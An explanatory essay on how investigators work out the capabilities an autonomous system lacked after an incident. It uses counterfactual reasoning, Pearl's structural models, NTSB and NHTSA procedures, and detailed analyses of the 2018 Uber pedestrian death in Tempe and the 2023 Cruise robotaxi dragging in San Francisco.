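# Deriving required capabilities for autonomous systems from analysis of their incidents

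## How investigators get from an incident to a required capability

When an automated car, a delivery drone or a software agent fails, the people who build or regulate it usually try to work out what abilities would have prevented the failure. They then turn the answer into a safety recommendation, a repair to every vehicle of the same type, or a test for the next version. Such a failure is called an incident, meaning an event in which a system did harm, came close to it or broke a rule it should have followed. A required capability is something the system must be able to do, under stated conditions and to a stated standard, to prevent the incident from recurring.

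Investigators often infer a required capability from what would have prevented the incident. Suppose an automated car reaches roadworks where a worker is holding up a stop sign because a digger is about to cross the lane. The car drives on and hits the digger. Investigators reason that the car would have stopped if it had recognised the sign, so it must be able to recognise hand-held stop signs. This conclusion may well be right, but it rests on three claims that need separate evidence.

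If a car fails to respond to a sign, it may have lacked the capability to recognise it. It may also have recognised the sign but given it too little weight in another part of the software, or mud may have covered the camera. Only a moment-by-moment recording of what the software registered can settle this, and such recordings often lack detail. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, complains in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* that federal regulators have set no requirements for recording what driving automation does, which leaves investigators with inconsistent data.

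Deriving a required capability from an incident also assumes that the capability would have been enough to prevent it. Recognising the sign helps only if the car does so from far enough away, then brakes, and then stops in time. *Causation in the Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this difficulty with a legal case in which a crewman falls off a tug and drowns. The tug has no life preserver because someone culpably destroyed it. Even if it had been there, someone would have had to think of using it, throw it in time, and get it close enough for him to reach. Whether each step would have happened is a guess, and the case of an automated car involves at least as many steps.

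The remaining claim is that engineers can build the capability without causing other failures. Road workers also carry stop signs under their arms and stack them on trucks, and a car that brakes hard for every one of them will eventually be hit from behind. The record of the crash with the digger contains no evidence about this, so investigators need evidence from other drives, including the many on which nothing went wrong.

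### The but-for test and where it misleads

The claim that the car would have stopped if it had recognised the sign is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had one thing been different. Courts in the English-speaking world use counterfactuals in the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. When investigators apply the test to a missing capability, the suspected cause is an absence, so they ask whether the car would still have hit the digger if it had been able to recognise the sign. If the answer is no, they have both a diagnosis and a remedy from one question, which is a large part of the test's appeal.

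Some incidents have joint causes, conditions that produce the failure only in combination. Suppose the car noticed the digger late and was also driving too fast, but would have had room to stop if it had made only one of these mistakes. The but-for test correctly identifies both as causes, but it doesn't determine whether to require a car that sees further or one that drives more slowly.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has proposed a way to separate joint causes. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, takes the textbook case of a fire that needs both oxygen and a lit match. The fire would not have occurred without either, yet people blame the match. Pearl's explanation is that striking a match is enough to start a fire wherever there is oxygen, which is almost everywhere, whereas adding oxygen is enough only where someone happens to be striking a match. He measures this with the probability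 of sufficiency:

PS = P(Y would be 1 if X were 1, given that X = 0 and Y = 0)

To apply the formula to required capabilities, let X = 1 mean that the system has the capability and Y = 1 that it avoids the crash. PS is then the probability that adding the capability would have prevented a crash, given that the system lacked it and crashed. An engineer can compare two candidate remedies by their PS values.

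Overdetermination is worse, because it makes the but-for test give a wrong answer instead of an incomplete one. A failure is overdetermined when two or more conditions are each sufficient for it, so that removing one changes nothing. Suppose the car fails to recognise the sign, and a fault in its braking software would have kept it from stopping anyway. Fixing either fault alone would not keep the car from hitting the digger, so under the test neither fault counts as a cause.

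In the standard legal example, two fires, each big enough to burn down a house, merge and burn it down. Courts call both fires causes, although neither passes the but-for test because the house would have burned without it. But where each of two failures to act would have been enough for the harm, courts mostly impose no liability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An engineer cannot copy that approach, because a car with two such failures needs both repairs. The practical answer is to change conditions in groups as well as one at a time. The work grows quickly, because ten suspect conditions make 1,023 possible combinations.

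In a related pattern, called pre-emption, one cause produces an outcome that a backup would otherwise have produced. In an example from *Pearl on Actual Causation* (Hitchcock, 2021), Suzy breaks a window with a stone, but Billy would have broken it if she had not thrown. Her throw still caused the break. Similarly, a human supervisor might grab the wheel and steer a car into a barrier that the software was about to hit. Under the but-for test, the supervisor did not cause the crash, because it would have happened anyway. Investigators who stop there miss a problem with how people take over.

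The test can also count irrelevant factors as causes. The car would have missed the digger if it had left its depot five minutes later, but that is no reason to require later departures. Speed is harder to assess because it affects both when a car arrives and whether it can stop in time. In one court case, a speeding train reached a spot just as a tree was falling there. A slower or faster train would have escaped, so the accident depended on the train's exact speed but arguably not on the fact that it was speeding. If a slower car would have missed the digger, the investigator has to check whether it would have had room to stop or would just have arrived at a different time.

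### Recomputing an incident in a model

To do better than intuition, an investigator needs an explicit model of what happened. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, builds such a model from equations, each of which fixes the value of one variable from the values of others, together with background conditions, written U, that the equations leave unexplained. Given some evidence e about the actual event, the probability that Y would have been y had X been x takes three steps to compute:

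1. Infer the background conditions from the record. In symbols, update P(u) to P(u | e).
2. Change one element. Delete the equation that normally fixes X and set X = x.
3. Recompute the outcome Y with the altered model and the inferred background.

The change in the middle step is an intervention, meaning that investigators deliberately change one element of a reconstructed or simulated incident and keep the rest fixed. An intervention affects only later events. In Hitchcock's example, if Suzy's stone somehow misses the window, she still threw it.

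Invented numbers for the car and the digger illustrate the procedure. The log shows that the car was travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when it detected the digger 20 metres ahead. It travelled 7.5 metres in the half second before it started braking, then braked over the remaining 12.5 metres and hit the digger at 8.7 metres per second. The log doesn't record how slippery the road was, but investigators can infer it from the loss of speed. The deceleration was (15² − 8.7²) / (2 × 12.5), or about 6 metres per second squared, which is low for hard braking on a dry road.

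Investigators then change only the distance at which the car registers that it must stop. The car needs 7.5 metres for the delay and 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres for braking, a total of 26.25 metres. The vague demand that the car recognise hand-held stop signs can now be given a standard and conditions. The car must recognise the sign from at least 27 metres away when travelling at 54 km/h on a road with enough grip to brake at 6 m/s².

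An investigator who assumed a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, instead of inferring what the road allowed, would have calculated that the car needed to react 22 metres from the digger. On the actual road, a car that reacted at that distance would still have hit the digger at about 7 metres per second.

Pearl gives a starker example of why the record matters. Imagine that one coin toss decides both whether a room contains oxygen and whether someone strikes a match in it. Experiments on many such rooms would show that striking a match starts a fire half the time. But if a particular room is not on fire, the coin must have left it without oxygen, and a match would have done nothing. Similarly, a remedy that works in half of all test runs may have had no chance of preventing the incident that prompted it, or may have been certain to prevent it.

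The answer depends on how accurate the equations are. Hitchcock shows that two reasonable models of the same simple story can disagree about what caused what, and no formal rule determines which model is right. In traffic, the least reliable equations are probably those for other people's behavior. If the car had braked earlier, the digger's driver might have braked too, or might have sped up to get out of the way. Engineers can also use re-simulation, which means running a recorded or reconstructed incident again in software with the system or the scene changed. The same doubts apply there, because a simulator is a larger set of equations and somebody has to decide how the simulated people behave.

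### Who investigates, and what they can produce

In the United States the work falls mainly to two federal agencies and to the manufacturers.

The NTSB has the broadest mandate. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), it establishes the facts of an accident, determines one or more probable causes and recommends ways to prevent similar accidents. A probable cause is the board's formal statement of why the accident happened, listed separately from contributing factors. The board does not investigate to assign blame or liability. It can subpoena evidence, and it alone decides how and when anyone tests the wreckage or extracts data from it. It can also admit a manufacturer as a "party" whose technical staff assist the investigation. A party that reviews its own procedures because of the accident must give the board its findings. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives a target of 12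 to 24 months for completing an investigation.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cannot make anyone follow its recommendations. In 2019 it asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to require a safety report from every company that tests a developmental automated driving system on public roads. (An automated driving system does all of the driving within set conditions.) In April 2026 the NTSB still listed that recommendation as open, with an "unacceptable response".

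The NTSB also does not always recommend the capability that seems to have been missing in a crash. In 2016, a car with partial driving automation, which steers and controls speed while a human driver must supervise, was in a fatal crash in Williston, Florida. According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the board then asked manufacturers to prevent such systems from working in conditions they were not designed for and to monitor more effectively whether the driver is paying attention. Neither request was for better hazard detection. The board treats poor hazard detection as a known limit of these systems and looks for safeguards around it. A single crash can therefore support a demand for better perception, narrower operating conditions or closer supervision, and all three may well pass the but-for test.

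NHTSA works from a legal question, whether a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* names four kinds of defect investigation, each with a target time:

- a defect petition, in which the agency considers a request from outside to investigate (four months);
- a preliminary evaluation, its first look at a suspected defect (eight months);
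- an engineering analysis, which goes deeper (18 months);
- a recall query, which examines whether an earlier recall was adequate (eight months).

A recall begins when a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, or when NHTSA presses for a recall or obtains a court order. The manufacturer must notify the agency and the owners and provide a remedy, the change that corrects the defect, free of charge. NHTSA then monitors the recall, according to one of its brochures. Honigman's *Part I Navigating NHTSA*, a law firm alert, reports that more than 27 million vehicles were recalled in 2024 and that manufacturers began the vast majority of recent recalls with little or no involvement from NHTSA.

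The manufacturer itself usually decides what capability was missing in an incident, writes the remedy and judges whether that remedy would have been enough. This makes sense because the manufacturer holds the logs and the software and is often the only one able to rerun the incident with something changed. But it also has an interest in a narrow diagnosis with a cheap fix. A recall query is the regulator's main chance to check the manufacturer's reasoning against events, because by then the remedy is in use and the regulator can see whether the incidents have stopped.

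### When there is no line of code to blame

In a conventional program, an engineer can sometimes find the missing capability by reading the code. If it has a rule for fixed stop signs but none for hand-held ones, the engineer can add the missing rule and say fairly exactly what it changes. Much of the software in automated vehicles instead contains learned policies, as do the language models inside software agents. A learned policy is a mapping from observations to actions that developers obtain by training on data instead of writing rules. What it has learned is spread across many numerical values adjusted during training, and no single value represents stop signs, so a developer can inspect them all and still not know why the car failed to stop.

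Investigators can still test a learned policy from the outside by changing what it observes and seeing how it responds. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, built a tool for this and tried it on a simulated car trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The car enters a junction without right of way because another car is signalling a right turn, but the other car goes straight on and they collide. The log alone is consistent with a careful driver misled by the signal, a reckless driver, or one that takes any opportunity to cause a crash.

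Two counterfactual questions distinguish a careful driver from a reckless one and a crash-seeking one. The first is whether a different signal from the other car could have led the car under investigation to stay put. The second is whether, if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling, it would have waited as if to bait the other car into passing in front of it. The answers are yes and no for the careful driver, no and no for the reckless one, and no and yes for the crash-seeking one. The tool translates the log into logical constraints and can relax them, so that one query covers a range of positions for the other car. An automated prover then establishes whether the car would have acted in a certain way throughout that range, or only might have.

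This is more than a handful of re-runs can show, but the method has limits that matter for required capabilities. Judson and colleagues need access to the program, which its owner has to grant. Their method also holds the surroundings fixed after the moment of the change, so it can show what the car would have decided, but not whether the two cars would still have collided. It does analyse the whole program, including the ordinary code around the learned part. In another of their test cases, a health-risk classifier gives a wrong result because the surrounding code misuses the trained model, although the model itself is correct.

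Changing what a policy observes is also different from giving it a new ability. An investigator can move the stop sign closer or make it larger in simulation, but can't switch on the ability to recognise hand-held stop signs while keeping everything else fixed. To add that ability, developers typically gather examples and retrain the policy, which can alter how the car behaves in scenes unrelated to roadworks. They then have to measure what else has changed on drives that previously went well.

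## The pedestrian death in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added an automated driving system it was developing. One employee, whom the company called a vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. Uber gave the NTSB the system's logs and a playback of what the sensors had registered, so investigators could follow the failure almost moment by moment.

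### The last 5.6 seconds

The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was traveling at 44 mph on a dry, lit road. Herzberg was crossing from the median, well away from any crosswalk. The table is based on the log in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
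|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
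| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | fully in the car's path |

Some of these figures differ from those first reported. In May, the local broadcaster KJZZ (2018) reported from the NTSB's preliminary findings that the system detected Herzberg six seconds before impact, determined that emergency braking was needed at 1.3 seconds, and was not designed to alert the driver. According to the final report, the system did sound an alert, but only 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres from her.

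The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software failed to predict where she was going. It based its predictions on a typical goal for each type of object, such as a vehicle continuing along its lane, and on the object's tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already found it. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded that history. An object classed as "other" had no goal either, so the software treated it as stationary and disregarded it unless it was directly in the way. Although Herzberg was moving, each time the software reclassified her it in effect treated her as a new object that had never moved.

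A stable label was not enough for the software to predict the pedestrian's path correctly. At 3.9 and again at 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had kept the same label long enough to use a little of her tracking history, but it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or a cyclist would.

At 1.5 seconds she was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. Uber's design defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 m/s², or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency the system withheld braking for one second. Uber called this "action suppression" and said it was meant to prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently. During that second the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the system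 gave no alert that the second had begun.

After the one-second delay, the car would brake if braking within the system's limits could still avoid the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The operator looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The car had slowed slightly before then, mostly because it was planning to turn right at the next junction.

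### What braking could have achieved

A car travelling at speed v with constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a. Dividing that distance by v gives the latest moment to start braking, counted back from when the car would otherwise arrive:

t = v/2a

At 19 m/s (about 43 mph), a car braking at Uber's limit of 7 m/s² needs 26 metres to stop, so it must start braking 1.4 seconds before it would reach the pedestrian. The software detected the emergency at 1.2 seconds, when the logged speeds put the car about 22 metres away, too close to stop within that limit.

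The limit on jerk considerably lengthened the stopping distance. At 5 m/s³ the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car covers 24 metres in that time. The full stopping distance is about 38 metres, so the car would have to start braking two seconds before it would otherwise reach the pedestrian. After the crash Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which cuts the stopping distance to 29 metres and the lead time to 1.5 seconds.

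The same arithmetic gives a rough answer for each change that Uber might have made, holding everything else as it was.

| Change | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| None | 39 mph |
| No one-second suppression | slightly under 39 mph |
| Hard braking allowed even if it can only soften the crash | 37 mph at best |
| Both of these, with the original jerk limit | 30 to 35 mph |
| Both of these, with the later jerk limit | 23 mph |
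| Collision predicted 2.5 seconds ahead, with the original limits | no impact; the car stops about 6 metres short |

The second and third rows are a case of overdetermination. Without the suppression, the car still would not have braked hard, because it could no longer avoid the crash. If it had instead been allowed to brake hard just to soften the crash, the suppression would have delayed that braking until 0.2 seconds before impact. An investigator who tested the two rules one at a time would conclude that neither mattered much, yet removing both and raising the jerk limit lowers the impact speed by 16 mph. Pedestrians survive slower impacts far more often, so Herzberg might have lived, though the arithmetic can't establish that she would have.

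The table assumes that the pedestrian stays where she was. But braking also delays the car's arrival, and a pedestrian who keeps walking may be out of the way by then. With both rules removed and the later jerk limit, the car would have arrived about a quarter of a second later, long enough for a person to walk about 35 centimetres. That would probably not have been enough here, but the effect grows quickly with earlier braking.

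Stronger braking is a possible alternative to earlier prediction. Tempe police found that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g, about 9 m/s², on that road. If it had reached that rate instantly 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have stopped with a metre and a half to spare. But brakes take time to reach full force, and a delay of a tenth of a second would have used up nearly two metres, more than that margin.

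The changes to emergency handling would mostly have lowered the impact speed, while earlier prediction would have prevented the crash. The requirement is therefore that, at 44 mph on a dry road, the system must predict at least two seconds ahead that a person crossing outside a crosswalk will enter its path, or about a second and a half ahead if it is allowed to increase braking force faster.

### Three candidates for the missing prediction

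That requirement does not specify what Uber had to change in the software. The NTSB gives three reasons for the wrong predictions: the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, it discarded an object's tracking history when the object's classification changed, and it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

Adding the missing goal for jaywalking pedestrians might have changed nothing, because the software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian. Correct classification looks more promising, because if the software had kept classifying someone as a pedestrian, it could have predicted a crossing from the person's observed velocity, even without an assigned goal. Keeping the history of her positions would have revealed her sideways movement under any label, but it is unclear whether the software would have given that movement more weight than its assumption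 that vehicles and bicycles follow their lane.

However, one passage in the report says that because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Elsewhere the report says that the system could identify pedestrians but would not expect them to jaywalk. If location affected the classification, the missing crosswalk goal and the wrong label both resulted from one design choice, and a single change might have fixed both.

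Re-simulating the crash could help settle this. Switching each of three changes on or off gives eight versions of the software, and the outcome with all three off is already known from the crash.

### Uber's re-simulation, and Volvo's

Uber reran the crash with a version of its software from September 2018. Uber reported that the new version detected Herzberg and correctly classified her as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. The software also predicted that she would cross into the car's path, and began controlled braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. According to the final report, this prevented the crash in the rerun.

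The numbers are consistent with each other. Four seconds before impact, the car was about 78 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 20 m/s. It could have stopped with a steady deceleration of 2.6 m/s², which is much gentler than emergency braking. If the new software did classify her and predict her path as Uber says, the car would have stopped in time.

It is much less clear which change was responsible for the better result. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the factual document behind the final report, says that Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a version with the new path prediction and emergency handling "as well as other changes". The test shows that these changes together were sufficient in a simulation of this incident, but not which ones were necessary or whether the sensors' improved classification contributed most. Later work on learned driving policies reruns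 failures more systematically, changing one element at a time.

Uber's developers also knew which scene the new software had to pass, and they had six months to study the crash. Neither NTSB document records whether they used its data in development. A version adjusted to fit this recording could pass without being much better at handling other pedestrians with bicycles. It would have been more informative to test the software on other crossings, with different clothing, speeds and lighting, or to count how often it braked for people who were not about to cross.

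Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased since it removed action suppression, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, instead of 45 mph. At 25 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs only 9 metres to stop. The lack of an increase on that loop is weak evidence about how the software would have behaved at the speed of the crash. The lower speed was itself a remedy, and perhaps a more dependable one than anything in the software.

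None of this suggests that Uber misreported its result. Fortune (2019) attributed the claim to the company, and the NTSB concluded only that some of the changes "could have directly affected the outcome".

The Volvo's factory-installed forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking could both respond to pedestrians, but Uber had them switch off whenever its own system was driving. In a separate simulation, Volvo tested these features with 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. They would have warned a driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Without any response from a driver, the car avoided her in 17 variations because braking delayed it long enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at under 10 mph.

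Varying the pedestrian's movements was better than rerunning the crash once, because it tested whether the result depended on exactly how she moved. But Volvo assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. It was also judging its own product at the top of its speed range. Volvo rated the pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph and said it could cut speed by at most 28 mph, so a car traveling at 43 mph would still be going 15 mph. The NTSB does not explain how this fits with simulated impacts below 10 mph.

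Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, recreated the crash on a closed course using the same model of Volvo and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. These tests are stronger evidence for leaving the factory automatic braking on than Uber's rerun is for any particular change to its software.

However, Uber and Volvo had considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Leaving the Volvo system on in March 2018 could have made the car unreliable. By December the companies had moved Uber's radars to another frequency and set priorities among the braking commands. The remedy was therefore feasible, but it required engineering work beyond leaving the Volvo system on.

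### Why the probable cause was the operator

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a television show. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34 percent of that time looking down towards the phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes.

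There is a strong case that the crash would not have happened if the driver had not been distracted. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg while the car was in a curve, but could have seen her once it reached the straight, 3.9 seconds before impact. It concluded that such a driver could have stopped in time by applying the brakes fully within 1.9 seconds of that point.

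This figure seems too cautious. It appears to come from subtracting the time the car takes to stop, 2.1 seconds, from the time to impact. But a braking car takes twice as long to cover its stopping distance as it would at full speed, so the right amount to subtract is v/2a, or about 1.1 seconds at 0.92 g. That leaves 2.8 seconds to start braking. Even a driver who took a second and a half to react would have had more than a second left, though the brakes would have taken some of that time to reach full force.

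"An attentive operator" is not a useful requirement, even though the counterfactual about the operator is a good one. Humans are very poor at watching automation for rare failures, as the NTSB says in the same report, and they get worse at it as the automation improves. This operator had completed the route 73 times. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's occasional video checks caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Another operator might well have been watching the road that night, but a company running 40 such cars from Tempe could not rely on every operator to do so every night.

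In *Death By Uber 4*, Green accepts the NTSB's emphasis on the inevitable loss of vigilance and finds it inexplicable that the board then named the operator as the probable cause. I would object more narrowly that the probable-cause label is meant to identify what failed last, whereas a recommendation has to identify something that someone can reliably change.

The board's own recommendations bear this out. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to a poor safety culture. Further factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It then issued six recommendations:

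- NHTSA should require safety self-assessment reports from companies that test on public roads, and should evaluate those reports (two recommendations).
- Arizona should require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and should have experts review it before granting a permit (two).
- The association of state motor vehicle administrators should urge other states to do the same.
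- Uber should finish setting up a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks.

The board did not ask for better pedestrian detection or path prediction in any of these recommendations. As it had after the Williston crash, it took the system's limits as given and looked for safeguards to compensate for them. It also acknowledged that a standard measure of perception would be difficult to devise.

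The results have been mixed. The NTSB closed the recommendation to the state administrators in 2020 and the one to Uber in 2024, after another developer had bought the Uber unit. In a letter to the federal trucking regulator, the NTSB (2023) classed NHTSA's response to both self-assessment recommendations as unacceptable.

### Asking which constraint went unenforced

The NTSB's findings involve factors ranging from a tracking rule to a state government, but listing them shows little about how they fit together. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) to analyse those connections. It builds on her 2004 accident model, which *Translating Systems Thinking into Practice* places among the main systems approaches to accidents. In that model, accidents result from inadequate control. Each level of an organisation or industry is supposed to enforce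 certain safety constraints on the level below, and the investigator asks which constraints were not enforced and why.

An analyst using CAST first identifies the hazard and the constraints that should have prevented it, then maps who controls whom, with what instructions and feedback. For each controller, human or software, the analyst asks what it was responsible for, what it did, and what model of the situation it was using. Finally, the analyst looks for weaknesses across levels of control, such as poor communication or gradual changes that nobody reviewed. The NTSB did not use CAST in Tempe, but its evidence fits the method well.

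| Level | Safety constraint | Why it went unenforced |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Avoid people on the road wherever they cross | It discarded tracking history and had no goal for crossing outside a crosswalk |
| Operator | Watch the road and brake when the software cannot | She was watching a show, after many uneventful trips, and got no alert when suppression began |
| Uber's managers | Back up the software's known limits | They switched off Volvo's braking, removed the second operator and rarely reviewed the cabin video |
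| Arizona | Permit only tests that manage their risks | It required no application for tests with a person in the car |
| NHTSA | Check that test programs have safeguards | Its safety reports were voluntary and it did not evaluate them |

The exercise is useful mostly for showing how the rows connect. Uber suppressed its own emergency braking and did without Volvo's because it relied on the operator to step in. Then, about five months before the crash, it went from two operators per car to one so that it could put more cars on the road. Fortune notes that other companies, including Cruise, used two. A new tablet had made it easier to log unusual events, but the remaining operator now had to log them as well as watch the road. Although each decision had a reason, together they left one tired operator to do the work of several safeguards.

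 The NTSB found no evidence that the operator was actually fatigued. The weakness was that so much depended on one person's attention.

CAST would therefore lead to the requirement that the system must not withhold emergency braking and rely on a human unless it has alerted her and has evidence that she is watching. Neither the software analysis nor the probable cause suggests this requirement. Uber met part of it after the crash by no longer suppressing emergency braking, returning to two operators and installing a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. Whether such monitoring works is a central question in the two fatal crashes involving Ford BlueCruise in 2024.

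CAST also finds unenforced constraints that did not affect the outcome. For example, Uber rarely carried out the drug tests that its policy required, and did not test the operator even after the crash. The NTSB treats this as evidence of a weak safety culture, but also found that impairment of the operator played no part in the crash. CAST would include the missed tests in its analysis, although a but-for test would exclude them. Including them is reasonable because the same neglect could matter next time, but CAST has no equivalent of the braking formula for estimating how much.

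The counterfactuals also get harder to check higher up the table. For example, it is unclear whether a permit process in Arizona would have saved Herzberg. After the crash, Pennsylvania introduced guidance under which a company testing above 25 mph needs either a second operator or one operator with enhanced training. Under a similar rule, Uber might have chosen the training and kept a single operator. The NTSB concedes that no comprehensive study had examined whether state rules of this kind work.

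### The objection from hindsight

All of these findings depend on knowing how the evening ended. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that such knowledge affects judgment. He gave people descriptions of unfamiliar historical events and told some of them how the events had turned out. Those people rated the reported outcome as more likely than the others did, even when asked to answer as if they did not know it. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts in the description they considered relevant.

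In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, Sidney Dekker, who writes on accident investigation, argues that a counterfactual such as "had the operator been attentive" describes something that did not happen, and so cannot explain what did. The investigator sees a single sequence of events leading to a crash, with obvious points at which it could have been avoided, while the people involved saw an ordinary shift. Saying what they should have done does not answer the important question of why their actions made sense to them at the time.

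Analyses of the Tempe crash contain several examples of the problem. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague standing with a bicycle and could see her from 637 feet away. But the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that somebody would be there. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in a concurring statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". To support this, he cited figures on pedestrian deaths at night and away from junctions, but they came from a study that the NTSB published six months after Herzberg died.

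Hindsight also encourages quick remedies aimed at whoever acted last. The psychologist James Reason (1997) observes that common responses such as "blame and train" may do little to make a system safer, while relieving the anxiety of people who need to be seen to act.

Prevention requires counterfactuals. Recommending a second operator, for example, assumes that crashes like this one would be less likely with two people in the car. An investigator who refused to make such claims could explain the operator's behavior that evening sympathetically and in detail, but could not advise the next company on how to prevent a similar crash. Dekker's objection is strong when a counterfactual is used to explain her behavior or to blame her, but much weaker when it is used to choose between remedies, provided that the investigator checks it against something other than the crash.

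One check against hindsight is whether people knew of the hazard beforehand, and the evidence that Uber did is fairly damning. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the company trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. Uber had prepared its human drivers for a hazard that its software had no way to predict.

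The crash record before the death, however, gave little cause for alarm. That stretch of road had no recorded pedestrian injuries in ten years. Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, most of them cases of other vehicles hitting the test car, and none had struck a pedestrian. A manager who looked only at these statistics in February 2018 might have taken them as support for going down to one operator. A reviewer of the design could have found the fault before any crash by asking what the software would do with an object whose label kept changing.

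## The pedestrian dragged by a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023

Losing track of a pedestrian also contributed to a crash in San Francisco five years after the one in Tempe. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman crossing 5th Street and threw her into the next lane. A driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, then hit her and braked to a stop. A twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

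Most of the public evidence comes from Cruise. The company gave California's utilities regulator a report it commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent as an appendix (Cruise, 2024). The safety engineer Philip Koopman merged the two firms' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). The table uses Exponent's figures and Koopman's reading of Exponent's graphs, with times in seconds from the robotaxi's impact with the pedestrian.

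| Seconds | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She enters the crosswalk ahead, against the signal |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.7 | 15.0 | She pauses in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.55 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and steering |
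| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 | It stops |
| 1.83 | rising to 7.7 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | falling | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | It comes to rest |

The impact and the dragging need separate analysis. Preventing the impact would also have prevented the dragging, but a car can end up on top of a person in many other ways, so the decision to move afterwards needs its own requirement.

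### Whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her

Quinn Emanuel correctly concludes that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan's driver. Cruise had no control over that driver, so its engineers needed to know what the robotaxi could have done.

The last opportunity came when the woman landed in the lane. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed her only if the software had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was the moment she landed. The software requested it about half a second later. Any system needs some time to process sensor data, so a requirement to avoid the impact this way would be unrealistic. A somewhat faster response would have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

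The robotaxi would have had much more time if it had responded to the Nissan's collision with the pedestrian. Exponent says that it might have hit her even then, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figure of 0.78 seconds. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, when the robotaxi was, based on its logged speeds, about 23 metres from the eventual point of impact. If it had taken a full second to respond, covering 8 metres, and had then braked at a moderate 3 m/s², it would have needed another 10 metres to stop, leaving 5 metres to spare. The published analysis omits much of Exponent's working, so an assumption that outsiders can't see may explain the discrepancy.

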